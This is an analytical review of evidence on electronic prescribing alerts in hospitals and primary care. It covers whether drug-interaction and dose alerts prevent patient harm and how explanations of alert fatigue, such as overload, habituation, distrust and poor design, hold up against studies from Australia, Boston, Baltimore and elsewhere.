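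That is as hard to prove as the claim that fewer alerts would have saved Lau. An alert might have stopped one of the two doctors, or the doctor might have overridden it. NHS England warned in the same response that frequent alerts can lead staff to overlook critical ones. *Alert Fatigue*, a patient-safety primer, goes further and concludes that the growing number of alerts makes harm more likely. Individual cases can illustrate that claim, but testing it requires comparing prescribers who see more alerts with those who see fewer.

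Hindsight makes all these cases look simpler than they were. An investigator who knows that fentanyl killed the patient can go straight to the fentanyl orders, while the anaesthetist saw them among 14 others. Judging a decision against a rule written beforehand helps to counter hindsight, as in a New Zealand investigation by Deputy Health and Disability Commissioner Carolyn Cooper (RNZ, 2025). That case involved software that recommends warfarin doses, rather than an order entry alert, and Cooper's account doesn't suggest that the pharmacist using it faced frequent warnings.

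On 7 September 2021, a man's blood test showed an INR of 5.6. INR measures how slowly blood clots, and his target was 2 to 3. The pharmacy's written instructions required the pharmacist to discuss any result above 5 with the patient's doctor, and the attached guideline called for another test within 24 hours. The pharmacist told the man to skip two doses and return in a week. He also ticked a box indicating that the doctor had reviewed the result, although there was no record of any contact with the doctor. The man had a brain bleed the next day and died.

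Cooper strongly criticized the pharmacist for departing from the instructions. She did not criticize his decision two weeks earlier, when the INR was within range, to set the dose slightly above the man's usual level. She wrote that a lower dose would have been better in hindsight, but that the rules allowed his choice. Even the clear breach on 7 September may not have caused the death. The man's wife said he had already had a headache for at least three days by then, so the bleeding may have begun before the test.

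## Are patients safer where the alerts are switched on?

Controlled studies have not shown that interaction alerts prevent injuries, but the studies are too small, even combined, to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Results for dose alerts are somewhat better, but most come from weaker studies. Override logs cannot show whether alerts prevent injuries, because a patient hurt after an override might have been hurt even if the doctor had heeded the alert, and most patients do well either way. A better test is to compare patients whose prescribers saw alerts with similar patients whose prescribers did not.

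Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for comparisons of this kind published from 1990 to the end of 2024. They found only eight, seven randomized trials and one prospective cohort study, with 43,413 patients in all. They report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means alerts made no difference.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, alerts vs no alerts | 95% confidence interval |
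|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Harm from the targeted interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

If prescribers would change 10% of risky orders without an alert, an odds ratio of 2.08 means they would change 19% with one, but the interval runs from barely more than 10% to 32%.

The result for harm is even less certain. Suppose drug interactions injure 100 of every 10,000 patients without alerts, which is close to the rate at three Australian hospitals that had none. With alerts, the best estimate is 86 injuries, but the interval runs from 56 to 134, so alerts might prevent nearly half of these injuries, make no difference, or increase them by about a third.

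A single trial would need about 74,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100 injuries to 86. That is more than three times as many patients as the eight studies had together. Five of the eight randomized whole groups, such as clinics or wards, rather than individual patients, which requires even more patients.

The comparison also measures the effect of alerts as prescribers use them, including overrides. If heeding an alert always prevented the injury, but prescribers heeded one in ten, alerts would reduce injuries by only 10%. The pooled result is about as consistent with this possibility as with alerts having no benefit even when heeded. It is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of switching alerts on, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular override was safe.

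The death rates were 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without. If the two groups were the same size and every study recorded deaths, that would be about 30 deaths with alerts and 15 without. Chance could reasonably explain a difference between such small numbers, but the result doesn't support the idea that alerts save lives. One study found that patients in the alert group left hospital three hours earlier, which Holbrook and colleagues call possibly irrelevant.

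### Five Australian hospitals

The move from paper to electronic prescribing gave researchers in Australia an opportunity for a controlled before-and-after comparison. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, studied two hospitals that switched on interaction alerts with their new system and three that left them off. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from six months before the change and six months after it. The design allows for improvements that come with any electronic system:

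effect of alerts = change at the two hospitals with alerts − change at the three without

Three-quarters of the patients had at least one potential interaction, and 48% had one that the pharmacists considered clinically relevant, meaning it could harm that patient. Of the 37,229 potential interactions, 200 (0.5%) caused harm. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of clinically relevant interactions or of harm.

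A separate analysis of the three hospitals without alerts shows how much the rate of harm depends on the denominator. The pharmacists looked up each patient's medicines in a standard reference work and counted every pair it listed as a moderate or severe interaction. They then judged whether each pair mattered for that patient and, if so, searched the record for signs of the expected harm. Two clinical pharmacologists decided whether the interaction had caused the harm. They attributed harm to 76 interactions in 11 patients, counting only cases where they thought the link was probable or certain.

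| Denominator | Number | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Potential interactions | 15,860 | 0.5% |
| Clinically relevant interactions | 4,285 | 1.8% |
| Clinically relevant interactions, both drugs given close enough together to interact | 2,904 | 2.6% |
| Patients | 1,170 | 0.9% |

If software had shown one alert for every potential interaction, prescribers would have seen about 1,440 alerts for each of the 11 patients harmed. Including harm that an interaction only possibly caused raises the number of patients to 27. Counting only cases where an interaction certainly caused the harm lowers it to three, none of whom suffered serious harm. The American studies found a higher rate, 1 to 5 events per 100 overrides, partly because most of those events were only possible ones and many of the patients were in intensive care, which the Australian analysis left out.

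The 11 patients had about seven harmful interactions each, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of drugs. A patient who becomes too drowsy on five sedating medicines has ten interacting pairs. At about seven per patient, the 200 harmful interactions in the full study would have involved about 30 patients, spread over two groups of hospitals and two periods. Even a simple trial would need roughly 4,700 patients in each group to be likely to detect a halving of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The study is therefore much better evidence about clinically relevant interactions, which affected almost half the patients, than about injuries.

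It also suggests why alerts based on pairs of drugs have so little effect. The pharmacists dismissed 73% of the potential interactions as irrelevant to the patient, most often because of the dose. In 55% of the clinically relevant cases, the patient was taking at least one more drug that added to the same effect, which a rule about two drugs doesn't take into account.

Harm became less common at the three hospitals even though they had no interaction alerts. The share of clinically relevant interactions that led to harm fell from 2.5% under paper prescribing to 0.9% under the new system. The share in which nurses gave both drugs also fell, from 72.9% to 61.9%. If these hospitals had switched on alerts at the same time, a simple before-and-after study would have made it look as if the alerts had cut harm by almost two-thirds. Some of the fall in harm may be chance, because so few patients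 were involved. When the researchers included possible cases and adjusted for differences between patients, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

A newer analysis of the five hospitals covers only opioids, which can dangerously slow breathing when combined with other sedating drugs. In *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026) followed 1,144 adults who received an opioid and at least one other medicine, 11 of whom came to harm. The alerts, which interrupted prescribers, were associated with lower odds of any potential opioid interaction (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.74), but not with lower odds of a clinically relevant one (1.06, 0.72 to 1.55).

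In that study, 74.0% of patients had a potential opioid interaction. An odds ratio of 0.55 would lower that share to 61%, which is a real change in what doctors prescribed. But 299 of the 847 patients with a potential interaction had none that the pharmacists considered clinically relevant. The alerts may mostly have removed interactions from this group, since it is easier for a doctor to drop an unnecessary sleeping pill than to find an alternative for a patient in severe pain who also needs a sedative.

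The comparison covers only five hospitals, so a new pharmacist or prescribing policy at one of them could produce or hide an effect of this size. The interval for clinically relevant interactions is also fairly wide. If 48% of patients would have had one without alerts, the true figure with alerts could be anything from 40% to 59%.

*Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, in Australian Pharmacist, quotes Baysari as saying that the alerts "had no impact". The data do not establish this for injuries. She advises hospitals not to turn on interaction alerts without smarter software behind them, because the alerts waste time and frustrate clinicians. Her advice holds if any benefit is too small to justify the lost time and frustration, and the figure of 1,440 potential interactions per injured patient supports that view.

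Baysari also had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals that would leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked. Government rules made such a comparison even harder in the United States. To qualify for the second stage of federal incentive payments, hospitals had to keep interaction and allergy checks on for the whole reporting period, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

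### Why another review found more benefit

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) comes to a much more favourable conclusion than Holbrook and colleagues. In this review, 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, and seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. (The abstract gives ten; the full text counts 11.) The review covers alerts of every kind, accepts studies without a control group and counts successes rather than pooling effect sizes. Each of these choices helps to explain the difference.

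The reviewers could tell which type of alert had produced the result in 43 of the 69 studies. The table shows how many comparisons found better prescribing for the alert types most relevant here, with the totals for all 69 studies below them.

| Alert type | Randomized trials | Before-and-after and time series studies |
|---|---|---|
| Dose range | 0 of 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Dose adjustment | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
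| Drug and laboratory result | 2 of 3 | 7 of 8 |
| Allergy | none | 4 of 4 |
| Interaction | 2 of 3 | 3 of 7 |
| All 69 studies | 8 of 13 | 50 of 56 |

Interaction alerts succeeded in five of the ten comparisons, one of the lowest success rates of any alert type. A review of interaction alerts alone would therefore have less favourable results, even if it used the same methods.

Study design matters at least as much. Four-fifths of the studies compared prescribing before and after the alerts were introduced, and 89% of these found an improvement, as did 62% of the randomized trials. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 12 of the 56 before-and-after and time series studies allowed for seasonal changes, and only 29 clearly had similar patients in both periods. Studies that find no effect may also be less likely to be published.

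An uncontrolled comparison can make an alert look dangerous as easily as effective. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* examined a warning about drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The warning had no clear effect on the heart problem it was meant to prevent (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.36), but the odds of death within a year were 79% higher after it was introduced. The warning is very unlikely to have caused that increase. For the antibiotic azithromycin, the study included 477 hospital encounters from before the warning and 14,951 from after it, and the two groups probably differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The same caution applies to an earlier before-and-after study in the 2025 review, which found that a different QT alert reduced prolonged intervals.

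"Better prescribing" can also mean different things. One alert in the 2025 review led doctors to type fewer prescriptions as free text, and others led them to prescribe more naloxone, an antidote to opioids. A trial of a nearly hard-stop alert against combining warfarin with Bactrim counts as a success because doctors ordered the two together less often. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. An alert that shortened courses of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery also counts as a success, although surgical infections rose afterwards, to a rate the researchers considered acceptable.

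Far fewer studies measure what happens to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, which covers primary and long-term care, includes 14 studies that reported error rates per patient, but only two that reported hospital admissions and two that reported deaths. Errors are much easier to count than injuries and far more common, so a trial that measures errors can be much smaller.

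The seven studies with better patient outcomes provide little evidence about interaction alerts, because only one tested them alone. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes that study, a Dutch trial in nine intensive care units that limited alerts to high-risk combinations and reduced the use of those combinations by 12%. Four of the other six studies date from 1994 to 2005 and found fewer serious drug injuries, shorter hospital stays, fewer falls and less kidney damage. AHRQ notes that research groups in those years often built and tested software for their own patients, whereas most hospitals now use commercial products that fit local needs less closely. The early results show that alerts can help patients, but a hospital that installs a standard product today has little reason to expect the same benefit.

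AHRQ's conclusion falls between those of the two reviews. The agency finds moderate-strength evidence that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors, and low-strength evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. These ratings apply to the whole package, including legible orders and standard menus. Some of the benefit may come from the electronic system itself, as results from the three Australian hospitals without alerts suggest.

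More trials have been done in primary care. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) pooled 74 randomized trials of decision support, reminders, feedback on prescribing and tools for patients. Decision support alone slightly improved measures of medication safety, with an odds ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.30). If 80% of prescriptions already met a safety standard, that would raise the share to about 83%. Combining decision support with feedback on each practice's prescribing gave an odds ratio of 1.75, which would raise the share from 80% to about 88%.

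Twelve of these trials measured adverse events and together gave an odds ratio of 1.17 in favour of the intervention. Expressed as the odds of harm, as in Holbrook and colleagues' review, that is 0.85 (0.77 to 0.94), almost identical to their 0.86. The interval is narrower than theirs, which makes the result statistically significant. However, it does not prove that interaction alerts work, because only two of the 12 trials counted adverse drug events, while seven counted hospital admissions, and eight tested combinations of tools. Tsang and colleagues also found signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Still, the agreement between the two reviews suggests that such tools may modestly benefit patients, and that few individual trials could detect an effect of that size.

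### Do dose alerts work better?

In the 2025 review, dose-range alerts improved prescribing in six of seven comparisons, while interaction alerts did so in five of ten. A plausible reason is that a wrong dose usually has an obvious correction, whereas heeding an interaction alert may mean giving up a drug the patient needs.

The evidence is weaker than the tally suggests. If the two types of alert were equally effective, a difference at least this large in favour of dose alerts would still occur by chance about one time in six. All six positive results come from non-randomized studies, and the one randomized trial, in long-term care, found no significant effect. Only one of the six studies also measured patient outcomes, and it found no significant difference in them.

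The tally by alert type also leaves out two studies of patients with poor kidney function. Both combined dose limits with advice on adjusting the dose and tested no other kind of alert. One, published in 2001, found better prescribing and shorter hospital stays, but the other, published in 2018, found no significant reduction in inappropriate doses. If the tally included them, dose alerts would still have a good, though not uniform, record on prescribing.

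Paula Hughes received too much paracetamol at a London hospital before her death. Oracle, which supplied the hospital's prescribing system, told the coroner that warnings against paracetamol overdose were available but that each NHS trust decided whether to enable them. The trust changed the system after she died. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the coroner wrote that the changes had "eliminated concurrent prescriptions of paracetamol-containing drugs" and greatly reduced doses that were too high for the patient's weight. This is encouraging, but the report gives no counts, and the changes may have included more than alerts.

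The strongest randomized evidence on dosing comes from alerts shown to pharmacists rather than prescribers. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts in pharmacy systems, describes a trial that checked certain drugs against patients' laboratory results. The trial counted an error if the patient should not have had the drug or was getting an inappropriate dose. Errors affected 1,853 of 3,796 patient-drug combinations (49%) under usual care and 1,195 of 3,639 (33%) with alerts. The alerts prevented about one error for every six combinations checked.

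The same review includes a study of an interaction alert for pharmacists that covered only eight drug pairs. In the month before the alert began, pharmacies dispensed these pairs together 21.3 times per 10,000 prescriptions. The rate then fell by 31% to 14.7. The study had no randomized control group, but it suggests that an alert can change practice when it covers a few critical pairs and reaches someone whose job is to check the prescription.

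## Do prescribers ignore alerts because there are too many?

The number of alerts is probably part of the reason prescribers ignore them, but no study has shown how large a part. Prescribers tend to accept fewer alerts when several appear together, and they often dismiss a familiar one within seconds. But when two US hospitals stopped showing their milder interaction alerts, prescribers still overrode about 90% or more of the more serious ones. Prescribers also respond differently to different types of alert in the same software, which would be surprising if the volume of alerts had worn them out.

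Most papers put high override rates down to alert fatigue. The term covers at least four explanations, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Why prescribers dismiss alerts | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Too many alerts compete for attention at once | Acceptance of every type of alert rises as soon as there are fewer |
| Habituation | Repetition makes dismissal automatic | Prescribers often accept a new alert at first, then less often and faster with each exposure |
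| Learned distrust | Most earlier alerts of the kind were wrong | Acceptance depends on how often each kind of alert is right, and recovers slowly after false alarms stop |
| Poor timing or design | The alert comes at a bad moment or is easier to dismiss than to heed | Acceptance of the same alert changes with its timing or layout, even if the number of alerts does not |

All four can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is overload, a hospital could remove almost any alerts to help prescribers attend to the rest. If the problem is distrust, it has to remove the false alarms, and prescribers may need months to notice the change. Distrust can be reasonable. In the Boston intensive care units, at most 17% of high-dose alerts warranted a change to the order, so a prescriber had good reason to expect the next one to be a false alarm.

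Prescribers override some alerts because they have read them and have a reason to continue. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians seldom overrode an alert if the patient had never taken this kind of painkiller. For patients who had, they accepted 70.8% of alerts if the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25.1% if it was more recent. The researchers chose the 409-day cut-off after looking at the data, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, the number of alerts made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for earlier prescriptions.

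### Alerts per visit and repeated alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared overload and habituation as explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. During 430,803 visits, the clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts, a combined average of nearly four per visit.

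Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). On that estimate, if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, those with five would accept about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was not lower among clinicians who saw more patients.

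These results fit overload, and the effect of repeats also fits distrust, since repeats seldom contain anything new to the clinician. But low acceptance could partly explain the higher number of reminders and repeats, because a dismissed reminder is likely to return at the next visit. This is hard to rule out because the analysis compared clinicians with one another.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with a rate ratio of 1.91 for each additional drug alert. If clinicians were overloaded because all messages competed for the same limited attention, they should have accepted fewer. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as how many medicines the patients took, may explain this.

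The study is much less informative about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, leaving the rate almost no room to fall. The estimated effect of each additional drug alert per visit ranged from more than halving acceptance to quadrupling it. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjustment for patient complexity. Both groups used the same software, so the number of alerts is unlikely to be the only thing that affects acceptance.

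When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted it the first time. The 99.9% could reflect habit alone, but it would also be expected if clinicians had already decided that the combination was acceptable and had no reason to reconsider.

The earlier research on overload that Ancker and colleagues summarize is similarly mixed. In a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts on the screen at the same time. In a randomized trial of public health messages, each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering the content by 41%. But neither the 2013 study of prescribers in Washington State nor the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found a correlation between the number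 of alerts and the override rate.

### How long do prescribers look at an alert?

Computer logs from a US children's hospital showed that more than 100,000 alerts stayed open for a median of 8 seconds, according to Baysari, Zheng and colleagues in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (2020). Staff closed frequent alerts after 7 seconds and took 11 seconds to close alerts that appeared only once.

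To test whether frequency causes this difference, Baysari and colleagues recruited 127 university students who had never used an order entry system. Each student entered 60 prescriptions, of which 10%, 50% or 80% triggered an alert. All of them then entered 20 more prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts.

| Alerts in the first 60 orders | Median time spent on each later alert | Correct responses to later alerts |
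|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 30 | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 48 | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent a third less time on each one but did not make more mistakes. The researchers suggest that these students had learned that they didn't need to read the alerts. Practice may be a simpler explanation, since a student who has seen 48 alerts knows where to find the important line.

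The share of early alerts that were relevant did not affect how quickly or accurately the students responded. This is only weak evidence against distrust as an explanation, because nobody told the students whether their responses were right, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the alerts were. Doctors rarely get that feedback either. The students were also much more likely to respond correctly when the right answer was to override the alert than when it was to cancel the order. Even people with no history of false alarms seem to favour the option that lets them finish the task.

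*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined how doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore responded to an alert asking whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The alert did not concern medicines. The hospital introduced it in March 2017, so the researchers could follow each of 1,152 doctors from the first exposure. By December 2018, the doctors had dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the 60th.

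The researchers gave each doctor a habit score, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (response − old score)

The response is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With an α of 0.1, a doctor's score is 0.10 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten in a row. Acting on the next alert would lower it to 0.59. Wang and colleagues compared each doctor's responses over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the score went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. The pattern was similar for interns and senior specialists.

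The score is a weighted record of past dismissals, so it could reflect either a habit or a lasting reason to dismiss the alert. The catheter alert reappeared every time a doctor opened the patient's chart until someone answered it, and patients triggered an average of 35 alerts each. A doctor who opened the chart to check a blood result might have deliberately left the catheter question for later. The measurement at the 60th exposure also leaves out many doctors, because they received an average of 57 alerts and many never reached 60. Those who did may have been quicker from the start.

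If an alert always has the same wording, a doctor can recognize it in two seconds without rereading it. Dismissing a drug interaction alert that fast is more worrying, because the drugs change from one alert to the next. But a short look can still be enough. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes an alert about treating sinus infections that clinicians typically closed after seven seconds. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after the alert was introduced.

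If habituation were the main problem, clinicians would accept a new alert less and less often. Ancker and colleagues looked for this in six newly introduced reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline in only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

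Results for drug alerts are hard to interpret. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* covers 2.7 million passive alerts in Seoul. The override rate began to rise faster after about a year, and was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases. But a habit of overriding alerts should form much sooner than a year, and the number of alerts also rose after the first year. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) cites a rise in allergy overrides at two hospitals from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, or about half a point a year. Staff turnover could hide faster habituation, because new doctors start without the habit.

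Junior doctors describe dismissing alerts automatically. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them in Australia in 2024 and 2025 for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some had started reading alerts carefully again after making a mistake, but later slipped back into the habit. Interviews with 20 volunteers cannot show how common this habit is, but they add evidence of it beyond what researchers infer from fast clicks.

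### What happened when a Boston hospital changed systems

On 31 May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its home-built outpatient record system with a commercial one. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before and after the switch. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and prescribers' acceptance of them fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. In March 2016 the hospital hid the mildest of the three tiers of interaction alert unless a prescriber asked to see it, which halved the number of interaction alerts and allowed a second comparison.

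| | Old system, Nov 2014–May 2015 | New system, June–Nov 2015 | New system, Sept 2015–Feb 2016 | Mildest tier hidden, March–Aug 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medication alerts per 100 orders | 9 | 36 | 35 | 28 |
| Acceptance, most severe interactions | 100% (hard stop) | 8.4% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Acceptance, middle tier | 29.3% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 9.2% |

The new system used a broader knowledge base, so prescribers might have accepted a smaller share of alerts simply because more of them were trivial. To check this, Wright and colleagues compared the six most common drug pairs from the old system's middle tier across both systems.

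| Drug pair | Accepted in the old system | Accepted in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Cyclobenzaprine and tramadol | 99 of 277 (35.7%) | 69 of 567 (12.2%) |
| Levofloxacin and warfarin | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |
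| Sildenafil and tamsulosin | 42 of 256 (16.4%) | 20 of 452 (4.4%) |

Acceptance fell for every pair, so a larger share of trivial alerts cannot fully explain the drop. The percentages may overstate the change, though. Four of the pairs triggered 1.8 to 3.9 times as many alerts as before, although the total number of orders was similar. The researchers could not explain the increase. If many of the extra alerts were repeats for the same prescription, a single decision to continue would be counted as several overrides. For those four pairs together, the number of accepted alerts fell only from 478 to 386.

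The two warfarin pairs give a cleaner comparison because their alerts became less common. Prescribers accepted 204 of 684 alerts (29.8%) in the old system and 77 of 502 (15.3%) in the new one. Acceptance of the same warning therefore probably fell by about half, rather than by two-thirds or more.

The data on the drug pairs cannot show whether overload, distrust or design was the cause, because all three may have got worse on the same day. Wright and colleagues think fatigue from the number of alerts played a real but limited part. Their main evidence is that hiding more than half of the interaction alerts raised acceptance of the remaining ones by only two to four percentage points.

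How much this proves depends on the extrapolation. The switch added 27 alerts per 100 orders, and hiding the mildest tier removed 7 of them. Acceptance of the middle tier, which had fallen by 21.8 points, rose by 2.3. If every alert removed had the same effect, then

gain from removing all 27 = 2.3 × 27 ÷ 7 = 8.9 points

and the number of alerts would account for about 40% of the fall. But removing a fifth of the alerts also multiplied acceptance by 1.33. If every further cut of a fifth did the same, it would take about six cuts to get back to 9 alerts per 100 orders, and acceptance would reach about 42%, well above the original 29.3%. In that case, the number of alerts could account for the entire fall. Both calculations go far beyond the data, and the small gain is therefore weaker evidence against overload than it looks.

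Other changes to the system support the case for poor design. The old system showed an interaction alert as soon as the prescriber selected the drug. The new one showed the alerts for all orders together at signing, after the prescriber had filled in the orders. One click could dismiss every alert, and the hospital no longer required a reason. The three tiers now differed only in colour, icon and label. Wright and colleagues consider this last change the most important, because middle-tier acceptance had risen from 10% to 29% when the old system first treated the tiers differently. But that earlier change also reduced interruptions, because it made the mildest alerts passive.

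Prescribers may also ignore alerts because they no longer trust them. Removing some alerts may not restore that trust, at least not within six months.

Evidence from the same hospital's intensive care units supports this. Wong and colleagues compared alerts from October to December 2011, under the old system, with alerts from the same months of 2015. Overridden alerts rose from 2.4 to 15.0 per 100 orders. Acceptance of interaction alerts fell from 27.1% to 3.0%, while acceptance of allergy alerts fell only from 9.3% to 6.6%. In 2015 both types appeared at signing, among many more alerts, so overload and bad timing should have affected both.

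The main difference was that the interaction rules had become much broader, while the allergy rules had changed little. This pattern best fits prescribers distrusting one type of alert. The comparison is imperfect because the two periods are four years apart and acceptance of allergy alerts was low to begin with.

Researchers can test the effect of timing without changing the software. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018) describes two kinds of prompt at an English hospital. Prescribers were less likely to act on a prompt to assess a patient's risk of blood clots if it appeared during a ward round. For a prompt to review antibiotics, the ward round made no significant difference. Interviews suggested that this was because doctors reviewed medicines during the round but usually left clot assessments until the afternoon.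 If general overload on busy rounds had been the cause, it should have reduced responses to both prompts.

### Fewer interaction alerts in Baltimore

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) describes a change much like the one in Boston. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. The share of medication orders with any alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after. Prescribers withdrew 7.4% of the orders that triggered alerts, up from 5.3%.

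One order could trigger as many as 21 alerts. When a prescriber withdrew an order with several alerts, the researchers could not tell which alert had led to the withdrawal, so they analysed orders with a single alert separately.

| Type of single alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
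| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The number of single interaction alerts fell by 77%. The paper gives the fall as 69%, but that is the drop in their share of all single alerts.

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but possibly only because the remaining alerts were the severe ones. The hospital's data did not separate severe from intermediate alerts before the change. Suppose there had been just as many severe alerts then, and prescribers had accepted the same 3.9% of them:

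intermediate alerts = 19,217 − 4,461 = 14,756

intermediate alerts accepted = 398 − 175 = 223, or 1.5%

Prescribers could plausibly have accepted 1.5% of intermediate alerts and 3.9% of severe ones. If so, the overall acceptance rate would have risen from 2.1% to 3.9% without any change in how they responded. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they could have compared severe alerts alone. The Boston study avoids this problem by following each tier separately.

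Duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test of overload in Baltimore because the hospital did not change the rules for either. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed at 7.7%, and the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than about 0.6 percentage points. Acceptance of allergy alerts fell, even after adjusting for differences in patients, staff and drugs. The before and after groups are not quite comparable, because some later orders counted as having a single alert only because their intermediate interaction alert had disappeared. But there is no sign that fewer interaction alerts made prescribers more attentive to other types.

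The number of alerts in one window may matter more than the total number a prescriber sees, although nobody has tested the two separately. This could explain why Boston saw a modest improvement and Baltimore did not. The Baltimore comparison looked at alerts that appeared alone in their window, so it tested whether prescribers paid more attention to each alert when they saw fewer over a day or a week, and apparently they did not. In Boston, hiding the mildest tier also left fewer alerts in individual windows, and acceptance of the two remaining tiers rose by a third or more in relative terms. The warfarin chart review also pointed to alerts appearing on the screen at the same time.

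### Do prescribers treat all alerts alike?

Ray, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) that if prescribers are too tired of alerts to read them, override rates should be similar for all alert types. In the 2016–17 Boston intensive care study of five alert types, the rates differed between types.

| Alert type | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% |
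| Dose | 96.8% |
| Interaction | 91.9% |
| Allergy | 83.6% |
| Age | 2.3% |

The same staff, using the same software in the same units, overrode almost every dose alert but almost no age alerts. At face value, this is strong evidence against alert overload as the main cause of overrides. The researchers suggested that the age alerts were the best fitted to the individual patient. Reviewers judged 18 of the 21 age overrides to be mistakes, which suggests that the warnings were usually right. The software also showed most age alerts earlier in the ordering process and proposed a substitute drug, so good design, as well as trust, could explain the difference.

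The 2.3% override rate for age alerts may be too low. When Wong and colleagues examined the hospital's logs from late 2015, they found that patients had received the drugs in many orders marked as cancelled after a cautionary age warning. The log recorded overrides only for age alerts about contraindicated drugs, and prescribers had overridden all four of those. If the same fault affected the 2016–17 data, many of the apparent acceptances were overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives a range of 2.1% to 87.1% for age alerts in different studies, so a very low rate is not typical.

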